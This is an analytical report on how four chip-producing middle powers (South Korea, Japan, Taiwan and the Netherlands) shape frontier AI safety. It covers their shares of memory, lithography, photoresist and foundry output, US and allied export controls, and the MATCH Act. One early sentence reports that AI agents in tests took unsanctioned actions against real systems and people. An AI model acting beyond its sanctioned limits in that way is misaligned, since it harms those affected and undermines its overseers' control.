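# How Chip-Producing Middle Powers Approach Frontier AI Safety: South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands

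## The countries, the chip supply chain and what frontier AI safety means

South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment, material and hardware behind the most capable AI systems, but companies in the United States and China build the systems. People in the four countries still face the risks, and their governments have no leading developer at home to license or inspect, so they have turned to export controls, AI laws, public institutes that test models, and international commitments. Analysts disagree about whether a strong position in the supply chain gives a country any say over the safety rules that leading developers follow. The answer depends largely on what each country makes, how soon a buyer could get it elsewhere, and whose technology goes into it.

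### Frontier AI and the middle powers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform many different tasks. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that generality concerns the range of a model's tasks, while the frontier is a comparison with other models of the day. A fully general model can therefore be years behind the frontier.

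Lawmakers need a threshold they can write into a statute, and both California and the EU base theirs on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth of that. A modern AI chip performs on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second. By rough arithmetic, one chip doing useful work 40% of the time would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶, and 30,000 chips would need about three months. A frontier developer therefore has to obtain tens of thousands of chips.

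Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from these models. It is narrower than AI policy, which also deals with biased hiring software, copyright and access to computing power. Severe harms include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control, meaning systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down. Some of this has already appeared in testing. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, counted nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

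Scholars of international relations have not settled on a definition of "middle power", and the criteria in use (military and economic strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, even how a government describes itself) produce different lists of countries. Writers on AI borrowed the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out places whose rules matter for other reasons, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. They define an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models.

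By their test, a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, as of July 30, 2026, published outside estimates showed that no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above 10²⁶ operations. France and Canada are the boundary cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release their own general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold. One weakness of the test is that it uses compute as a stand-in for capability, so if a company reached the frontier with unusually little compute, its home country would still be classified as a middle power. Another is that it depends on where a developer is headquartered. The United Kingdom counts as a middle power although Google DeepMind works from London, because DeepMind's parent company is American.

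The sample includes South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, but it covers the Netherlands only through the EU's rules. Using the term for Taiwan is not a claim about its diplomatic status.

### How an AI accelerator is made

Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Four US companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) lead in designing them, and other companies manufacture them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides an accelerator into three critical components: logic dies that do the computing, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds them data, and the advanced packaging that joins the two.

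Chip production starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to transfer a circuit pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The immersion version of these machines sharpens the focus with a film of very pure water, and chipmakers can use it to reach the 7-nanometre generation, or "node", by exposing the same layer several times. Anything much finer requires extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). In an EUV machine, a laser from the German company Trumpf strikes droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning the tin into plasma that emits the light. Mirrors from Zeiss, another German company, guide the light to the wafer.

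Only ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes commercial EUV machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts its share of the immersion DUV market at 98.7%. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. China has the strongest reason to build a substitute, since export controls have kept every EUV machine out of China. Based on ASML's history, the paper estimates that Chinese-made immersion DUV machines will reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s.

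ASML's history alone is weak evidence for a forecast of China's progress, because Chinese firms can follow a route that ASML has already found and have heavy state support. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. His EUV prediction is closer to the forecast based on ASML's history than it looks, because ASML's own EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. Analysts quoted by Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, did not think that Chinese DUV machines endangered ASML's lead. Even ASML cannot add machines quickly. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reported that demand would probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028.

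Japan dominates the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive film that coats the wafer, and of the machines that apply it. These machines, called coater/developers, spread the film over the wafer and later wash part of it away to leave the pattern. Tokyo Electron makes more than 90% of them, according to *日本半導體隱形功臣* (吳, 2026). The market research firm QYResearch, quoted by Digital Today, estimates that three Japanese companies (Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical) hold about 90% of the market for the photoresist used with EUV, while TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of 95% for Japan's share. Hoya, another Japanese company, leads in the blank plates from which mask makers produce EUV masks.

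It is harder to predict when China will replace these materials than when it will replace the lithography machines. *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese suppliers speeding up investment in advanced products, in a world market worth $73.2 billion. But China's photoresist industry started about two decades late, and no Chinese factory runs EUV production on which a supplier could prove its EUV resist. A Chinese substitute for the best Japanese resist is therefore unlikely to come into large-scale use much before a Chinese EUV machine does.

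The next step is fabrication, in which a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, repeats a cycle of coating, exposing and etching many times to build up the logic die. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity at the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre nodes, on which AI chips rely, as Epoch AI notes, and its lines there are fully booked. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now sells 2-nanometre chips, while 7 nanometres is still the most advanced node in China. Chinese foundries have no effective way to make chips below 7 nanometres without EUV machines, so a Chinese equivalent of TSMC is at least as far off as a Chinese equivalent of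 ASML. Samsung could take over some orders sooner, but it starts from a small base and any large shift would need new factories.

Memory comes mainly from South Korea. HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed next to the logic to shorten the distance data travels. SK hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment firm Bernstein, cited in 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026), estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, based on regional export statistics rather than company accounts.

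Buyers have little chance of getting more memory elsewhere soon. All three makers have effectively sold out, and some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. The main new memory factories will not start until 2028, according to Counterpoint's timetable in 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The Chinese maker CXMT increased its share of the ordinary memory market from 4% in mid-2025 to 9% in the third quarter of 2026, but it does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking.

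The stacks then go to TSMC for packaging. Its process, known as CoWoS, sets logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. TSMC essentially controls the world's capacity for this step as well. When supply ran short, it expanded CoWoS output considerably within about a year, but it was adding to its existing lines. A newcomer would have to master the process and then persuade chip designers to trust it.

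### When a large share is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace. Market share is a poor guide to which steps qualify. TSMC's 72.5% share covers all foundry work, including older chips that customers can buy from several other companies, but its leverage over AI depends on the much narrower business of leading-edge logic and CoWoS. Japan is thought to have over 70% of the overall photoresist market, but its position is strongest in EUV resist. Zeiss would rank very low among chip companies by revenue, yet ASML cannot build an EUV machine without its mirrors.

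Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market fell from 64% to 50%, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Buyers could evidently move a large part of their orders from one firm to the other within a year. South Korea's combined share changed little, from 79% to 83%. Whatever chokepoint exists therefore belongs more to the country than to either company, and the South Korean government can use it only if it can direct both.

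Shortages are a separate issue from how hard a supplier is to replace. According to Epoch AI, packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. Epoch expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027, and advanced logic is likely to become a more serious limit over the next few years as new AI chips move to the 3-nanometre node. Everyone still had to go to TSMC after CoWoS capacity grew and the packaging shortage eased. A shortage raises prices and profits while it lasts. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM, was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments grew by only about 4%. Revenue shares in such a market reflect prices as much as how hard each supplier is to replace.

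### American technology inside the chain

None of these companies could work as it does now without American suppliers. Engineers design advanced chips with software that comes mostly from Synopsys and Cadence, both in California. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix use tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. ASML's machines use light sources made in the US by Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013.

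The dependence has legal consequences, because Washington can attach conditions to goods made abroad with US technology. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a US rule of December 2024 covers foreign chipmaking tools that contain any US-origin chip. The rule counts a chip as US-origin if US machines helped to make it, which includes practically every chip.

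The United States is also the main customer. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's HBM (by value) and of its CoWoS capacity. Their share of advanced logic output was much smaller, at about 12%. China used to be a serious alternative for the Korean memory makers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks there in December 2024 alone, before new US controls nearly closed that market.

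But Washington also needs its partners. CSIS lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints, and Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the countries that make memory and chipmaking equipment. Both sources concern controls on China, where allied cooperation is clearly valuable to Washington. It is much less clear whether the same dependence would give these countries any influence in an argument about model safety.

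### The four countries compared

| | Supply-chain position | Main customers | Leading domestic models | Framework law | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 83% of HBM (Q2 2026) | Nvidia and other US chip designers | EXAONE (LG), A.X (SK Telecom), Solar (Upstage) | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Safety Institute, opened 2024 |
| Japan | 90% or more of EUV photoresist and of coater/developers | Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, China and the US | PLaMo (Preferred Networks), tsuzumi (NTT) | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | AI Safety Institute, opened 2024 |
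| Taiwan | TSMC alone has 72.5% of foundry revenue (Q2 2026) and nearly all CoWoS packaging | Nvidia, Apple, AMD and other chip designers | TAIDE (state-backed), Breeze (MediaTek) | AI Basic Act, passed December 2025 | AI Evaluation Center, opened 2023 |
| Netherlands | All commercial EUV machines; 98.7% of immersion DUV | TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Intel; Chinese chipmakers | GPT-NL (publicly funded) | EU AI Act, 2024 | The EU's AI Office in Brussels |

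A framework law in the table is a statute that sets principles, establishes institutions and imposes some duties for AI as a whole, and leaves the detail to later rules. A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and develops ways to test them, whatever its official name.

The four countries' chip industries have different customers, which matters politically. South Korea's HBM and Taiwan's AI chips go overwhelmingly to American designers, while the Netherlands and Japan sell to factories, many of them in China. China accounted for 19% of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2026, down eight percentage points from a year earlier, and the combined Chinese sales of wafer-processing equipment by three large Japanese toolmakers fell by nearly 20% (TrendForce, 2026). ASML said it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing'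 in Europe in 2026*), so the company that matters most to the Dutch government earns almost all its money outside the EU, whose AI law applies to it.

The domestic models serve mainly local languages, companies and public services. Japan, for example, pays for Japanese-language models for government use but relies on Nvidia and US cloud companies for computing power and access to frontier models. Chatham House, the London think tank, calls this strategy hedging and puts Singapore in the same group. It treats ASML and TSMC as examples of a different strategy, specialisation, in which a country tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain.

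Three other countries are useful comparisons for the four. Germany has leverage over EUV lithography because Zeiss and Trumpf supply key components, though it does not make the finished machine. Like the Netherlands, it is covered by the EU's AI law. Israel's Tower Semiconductor is the world's seventh-largest foundry, with quarterly revenue of $460 million, partly from chips for the optical links inside AI data centres, but larger rivals could do much of what it does. The United Kingdom plays a small part in chip manufacturing but has a well-known public institute for testing AI. It also had a leading AI developer of its own, DeepMind, until Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss.

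## Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools

The US government can block a sale between a Dutch company and a Chinese one even if no American is involved. Chip companies in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore work under both their own government's export rules and those of the United States. The two sets of rules overlap but are not identical, and Congress is close to passing a bill that would force them to match.

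### How US controls apply abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls on chips. CSIS distinguishes four kinds. List-based controls apply to goods, software and technology that the Commerce Control List describes by their technical properties, and exporters may need a licence to ship them. End-user controls depend on the buyer and work mainly through the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that the US government regards as acting against its security interests, including Huawei and the memory maker YMTC. End-use controls depend on how the buyer intends to use the item, and since October 2022 they have covered the production of advanced chips in China. Services controls restrict what American citizens and companies may do to help such production, even when the equipment has no American content.

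A licence permits a particular transaction, so a control's effect depends on how BIS treats applications. Applications to sell controlled chips to China have generally faced a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS refuses them unless it sees a good reason not to. CSIS describes this licence requirement as a ban in practice. The Trump administration has since loosened the policy for Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip, which BIS can now license case by case.

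These controls bind a foreign company only if its goods are "subject to" US jurisdiction. Goods shipped from the United States always are. BIS claims jurisdiction over goods made elsewhere mainly through two rules.

Under the minimum-US-content (*de minimis*) rule, a product comes under US jurisdiction if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for China. An $80 million machine containing $12 million of such parts would be below that threshold, at 15%, so the rule would not apply to it. If BIS lowered the threshold to zero, a single controlled part would put the machine under US jurisdiction.

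Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip with no American parts can fall under US jurisdiction if its maker used American software or technology, or a factory whose main equipment derives from them. BIS wrote a version of this rule for Huawei in 2020. Because TSMC's factories used American tools, it stopped making chips for Huawei that September and lost its then second-largest customer. In December 2024 BIS applied the same method to high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK hynix use American tools to make this memory in South Korea, so they now need a US licence to sell it to China.

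### One machine, two legal systems

A hypothetical sale to SMIC, China's largest foundry, shows how these rules interact. The product is ASML's NXT:1980i, a DUV immersion lithography machine built in Veldhoven. SMIC has been on the US Entity List since December 2020, but that alone would not stop the sale, because the list covers only goods under US jurisdiction.

ASML's DUV machines have not contained enough American parts to reach the 25% threshold, so in October 2023 BIS set the threshold at zero for one class of lithography machine bound for factories making advanced chips. It defined the class by overlay, the error in how a machine lines up each new layer of the circuit with the layer below. The Dutch government already required licences for machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, and the new American rule covered those between 1.5 and 2.4. The NXT:1980i fell into that range,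 so ASML needed American permission to sell it to SMIC even though no Dutch licence was required.

The American rule did not apply if the exporting country put the same machine on its own control list, which the Netherlands did in September 2024. In December 2024, BIS issued a much broader rule that can apply to practically any foreign chipmaking tool with a chip in it. But the rule exempted tools shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

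For now, the Dutch government decides whether ASML can export the NXT:1980i. ASML needs a Dutch licence to ship the machine anywhere outside the EU because of its technical capabilities. SMIC's listing on the American Entity List has no legal effect in the Netherlands, though Dutch officials can take the buyer into account. If they grant the licence, the machine will need years of calibration, repairs, spare parts and software updates in China. CSIS found no allied government that controlled such services for advanced chip production. ASML's competitors in California face stricter rules.

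An exemption in US regulations leaves this decision to the Dutch government, but the US government can withdraw the exemption, so Dutch independence here is limited.

### The four countries' own controls

The Netherlands introduced its licence requirement in a June 2023 regulation that took effect that September. EU law has no common control on these machines, but it lets member states control unlisted goods "for reasons of public security", including the prevention of terrorism, or for human rights reasons. The Dutch government relied on that provision. Because EUV machines were already shut out of China, the regulation in practice applies to DUV machines. China still provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, and ASML expects about 20% this year.

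Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, under its 1949 foreign exchange and trade law. The list is wider than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make more kinds of tools. It has eleven entries for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories. China is not among them, but the regulation does not single it out, and Reuters reported at the time that Tokyo would not presume that export licence applications should be denied. Washington had to persuade Japan to adopt the controls. Park describes a controversy in Tokyo, where some politicians and business leaders feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers on whom Japanese firms relied heavily.

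Taiwan controls exports through a list of strategic high-tech commodities and a list of foreign entities. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that no ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies in the way the United States had. Taiwan changed that in June 2025 by adding 601 entities, including Huawei and SMIC, to its list. Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to sell them controlled goods. The change had little effect on TSMC, since US rules had already blocked its sales of advanced chips to them. It mattered more for smaller Taiwanese suppliers of materials, parts and factory construction, whose sales might not fall under American jurisdiction. Laws outside Taiwan's export control system also restrict its citizens and companies from helping the Chinese chip industry.

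South Korea has a conventional list of strategic goods and a law on industrial secrets that it uses unusually often. The government has repeatedly used that law to stop Korean companies from transferring technology to China, even where it saw no link to weapons, because it wants to protect the companies' competitive position. For memory chips, the effective limit on sales to China comes from the United States. The December 2024 US rule covers high-bandwidth memory sold from South Korea, with a possible exemption if Seoul adopts equivalent controls. The Netherlands and Japan got an exemption for their tools because they had their own control lists, so a country that controls its own exports keeps more say over what its companies can sell.

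### Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China

South Korea is most exposed to export controls through its companies' factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory, which is used for storage, in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Industry estimates have commonly put Xi'an at 30% to 40% of Samsung's flash output, and Wuxi at the same share of SK hynix's DRAM output. These factories need a steady supply of American tools and parts, which the end-use controls of October 2022 would have cut off.

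BIS first gave both companies a one-year reprieve. In October 2023 it made them "validated end-users", a status that let them bring in approved equipment indefinitely without separate licences. In August 2025 it announced it would withdraw the status at the end of that year. It said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or technological upgrades. At the end of December 2025 both companies received an annual licence for 2026 instead. TSMC, which has a factory in Nanjing, also received one.

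An annual licence keeps the factories open but lets Washington renegotiate every year. Memory makers plan a factory's equipment several years ahead, and a plant that cannot upgrade slowly loses value as competitors advance. Neither company can avoid this problem by buying only Dutch or Japanese tools, because some manufacturing steps depend on American machines.

### Gaps in allied law

No US ally has a close equivalent to the American export control system. Most allies' laws grew out of agreements meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The most relevant agreement for chip tools, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires consensus among its members, including Russia. Adding an item can take up to three years, and the founding document rules out controls aimed at a particular state.

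Governments can still add items to their national lists, as the Dutch and Japanese did. Beyond that, CSIS found their powers much thinner:

- No ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so their controls stop largely at their own borders.
- The EU and its member states had no end-user list and had to use sanctions law against particular companies. Japan's list covered only entities linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
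- End-use controls covered weapons and military applications, with a possible exception in EU law, and did not extend to making advanced chips.
- Services controls applied only to weapons of mass destruction. Washington has the same starting point, but since 2022 it has counted help with advanced chip production as potential support for such weapons.

Companies can avoid export controls that do not reach across borders by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for several chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese companies responded by legally moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which defeated much of the purpose of the tighter licensing.

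CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement capacity matter as well as legal authority. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls in March 2023 under laws they already had, but Japan did not enforce them until July and the Netherlands until September. Chinese buyers used the delay to import more chipmaking equipment. China's imports came to $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of them came from those two countries. The CSIS conclusion supports the American view that allies could have done more, but it also suggests that new legal powers would achieve little if officials in The Hague or Tokyo did not want to use them.

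### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress have responded with the MATCH Act, short for the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 2 with sponsors from both parties. A Senate version followed on April 13, sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats.

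As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the equipment and the Chinese factories to be controlled. Diplomats would meanwhile ask allies to impose country-wide controls on that equipment and to refuse to supply or service the listed factories. After 150 days, the departments would have to certify that every ally making such equipment had complied, or name those that had not. They would then have to extend US controls directly to the equipment from the countries they named.

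The bill uses every method of reaching foreign goods described above. It would cover direct products of American technology, anything with more than zero controlled US content, and tools containing chips presumably made with American equipment. It would also end the argument over overlay by covering all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", and it would cover certain etching and deposition tools. The US could lift its controls for an ally that later adopted matching ones, and the act would lapse after five years.

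As a concession to South Korea and Taiwan, the bill exempts existing factories in China as long as they stay owned by companies from outside China and the other countries of concern. The exemption would cover the plants Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC already have there, but not any new ones.

When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on April 22, Baumgartner offered a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee advanced the bill that day.

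| | As introduced | Substitute text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to supply listed factories | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing machines in listed factories | Licence needed, and denied | Licence needed |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

The substitute also lists components for officials to consider controlling, including deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers. ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, so German industry has a direct interest in which components officials choose.

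#### The American case

Supporters of the bill start from the fact that American toolmakers are barred from selling to many Chinese factories that their foreign competitors still supply. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* on the bill says that Dutch and Japanese companies sell and service tools containing advanced American technology because their countries have no matching restrictions. This is overstated, since both countries do have restrictions, but gaps remain. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in 2023 that the Dutch and Japanese controls would not cover their citizens' support for Chinese factories, blacklisted buyers, or China's own toolmaking industry. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, says in a press release from Representative Michael Baumgartner's office that Beijing uses front companies to get around rules aimed at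 particular companies. A country-wide control would remove most of the advantage of using a front company, because exporters would no longer need to identify the real buyer.

The strategic argument concerns DUV machines, which engineers use to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips by exposing each wafer several times, at higher cost and with more defects than with EUV. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be in use, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, calls these machines "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain" and argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

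That forecast comes from a group campaigning for the bill, but it fits what is known about the machines. They need constant servicing by ASML's engineers, and Chinese substitutes may not reach large-scale use until the mid-2030s. A ban on new sales would leave existing machines running, but a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what China can already make, which is why the bill's supporters and ASML both care so much about it.

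The bill also has a commercial motive. The substitute text would bar officials from using the extension in any way that harms American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries. The main Dutch chip company competes with American ones in parts of the market, so this wording makes it harder for the Dutch to accept that the bill is only about security.

#### Dutch and European objections

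The Dutch government has objected more to how the US imposes export controls than to the controls themselves. Its foreign ministry told POLITICO that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. On November 26 he told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. He said the government's priority was to have the bill removed from the US defence budget bill, because its inclusion there made adoption much more likely. Ten members of parliament submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions,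 according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

Sjoerdsma took the matter to a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, where Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed him. Several ministers raised it with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, as saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He also said that Europe's controls were effective and had no leakage. The figures on DUV purchases do not settle that claim, because a machine that a Chinese company bought lawfully has not leaked, and the two sides disagree about which sales should be lawful.

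The usual estimate of ASML's potential loss, $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, covers servicing. IO+ reported that up to $9 billion is at risk when sales of new machines are included. That figure is plausible, because ASML had sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a fifth of that over four quarters would be more than €9 billion. The actual loss could be smaller, at least at first, because demand from other customers is likely to exceed what ASML can build in 2027 and 2028, so they could buy some of the machines that would have gone to China. But ASML would have nothing to replace the service income from machines already in China.

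ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. China already has strong reasons and heavy state funding to build them, so the extra incentive may be modest. But a ban would also give Chinese toolmakers customers who could no longer buy from ASML, and experience running their machines in working factories. Other critics of the limits expect Chinese companies to take apart and copy the machines they have. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out in any case.

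Under decrees that China adopted this year, a foreign company can face severe penalties if it breaks a contract because another country's sanctions require it to. If the bill passed and Beijing enforced the decrees, ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law when a customer in Shanghai asked for a repair.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing by Tokyo Electron as well as ASML, and Japan would have the same deadline as the Netherlands. But the diplomatic campaign against the bill has come from the Netherlands and, since late November, from Europe more widely. In 2023, Japan accepted controls under American pressure, despite objections at home, but kept them looser than Washington's. That is the best available guide to what it might do if the bill became law, though looser controls would no longer be enough, because allies' controls would need to have "the same practical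 effect" as American ones.

#### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act's chances depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July the Senate's version was due to include the MATCH Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or similar monitoring for exported AI chips. The Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

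The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the three chip measures, while conservative groups pressed Republican leaders to keep them. After reports linked Jensen Huang of Nvidia to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that a consensus on limiting chip exports was growing, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

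On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Politico, cited in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. It also reports that the negotiated version keeps the 150 days but softens the servicing ban, so ASML and others could service restricted machines in China with American permission. In early December Congress had not yet voted on the combined defence bill, and Senator Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it.

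If that version becomes law and BIS routinely approves the servicing licences, Huawei's machines would keep running and ASML would keep most of its service income. If BIS routinely refuses them, the effect would be the same as the original ban. Either way, an American agency would decide whether Dutch engineers may repair Dutch machines in China, which The Hague has objected to from the beginning.

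### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Export controls on machines and chips depend on the goods crossing a border. A Chinese developer can avoid them by renting Nvidia chips in a data centre in a country such as Japan or Malaysia and sending its data there. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department issued guidance on when exports of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China need a licence. The guidance did not cover data centres that companies headquartered elsewhere own and rent to Chinese customers.

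BIS addressed remote access to chips in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access". The control therefore still applies after a chip is delivered and depends on whom the operator serves. A Japanese cloud company with Nvidia hardware in Osaka now has to consider US export law before it signs a large Chinese customer. The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions against this practice. If enacted, they would be more durable than a regulation, which BIS can rewrite.

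The rule may affect Chinese AI sooner than the MATCH Act, because a data centre operator can end a rental contract in days, while a servicing ban would take years to weaken Chinese factories. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the hardware that the rule covers, but their governments have no say under the rule in who may use that hardware.

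### What the controls are for

The official reasons for all these measures concern security, mostly military security. The MATCH Act's opening findings refer to AI's effect on "military affairs and the balance of power" and to China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology. The legal ground for the Dutch controls is public security. Japanese officials said the controls on the 23 items were meant to prevent military use, without naming a country, and Taiwan said its 2025 additions were needed to stop arms proliferation and address other security concerns. Some American officials have been more direct about rivalry. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said "No way are we going to let them catch up" in December 2023.

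None of the controls on chips and tools depends on how a developer tests its models, what it discloses, or whether people can shut its systems down. An American company can buy 100,000 accelerators made in Taiwan with Korean memory without showing any government a safety plan, while even the strictest testing would not help a Chinese company get a licence. The controls came closest to addressing frontier AI safety in January 2025, when a US rule extended them to the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training), partly out of concern that such models could help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May.

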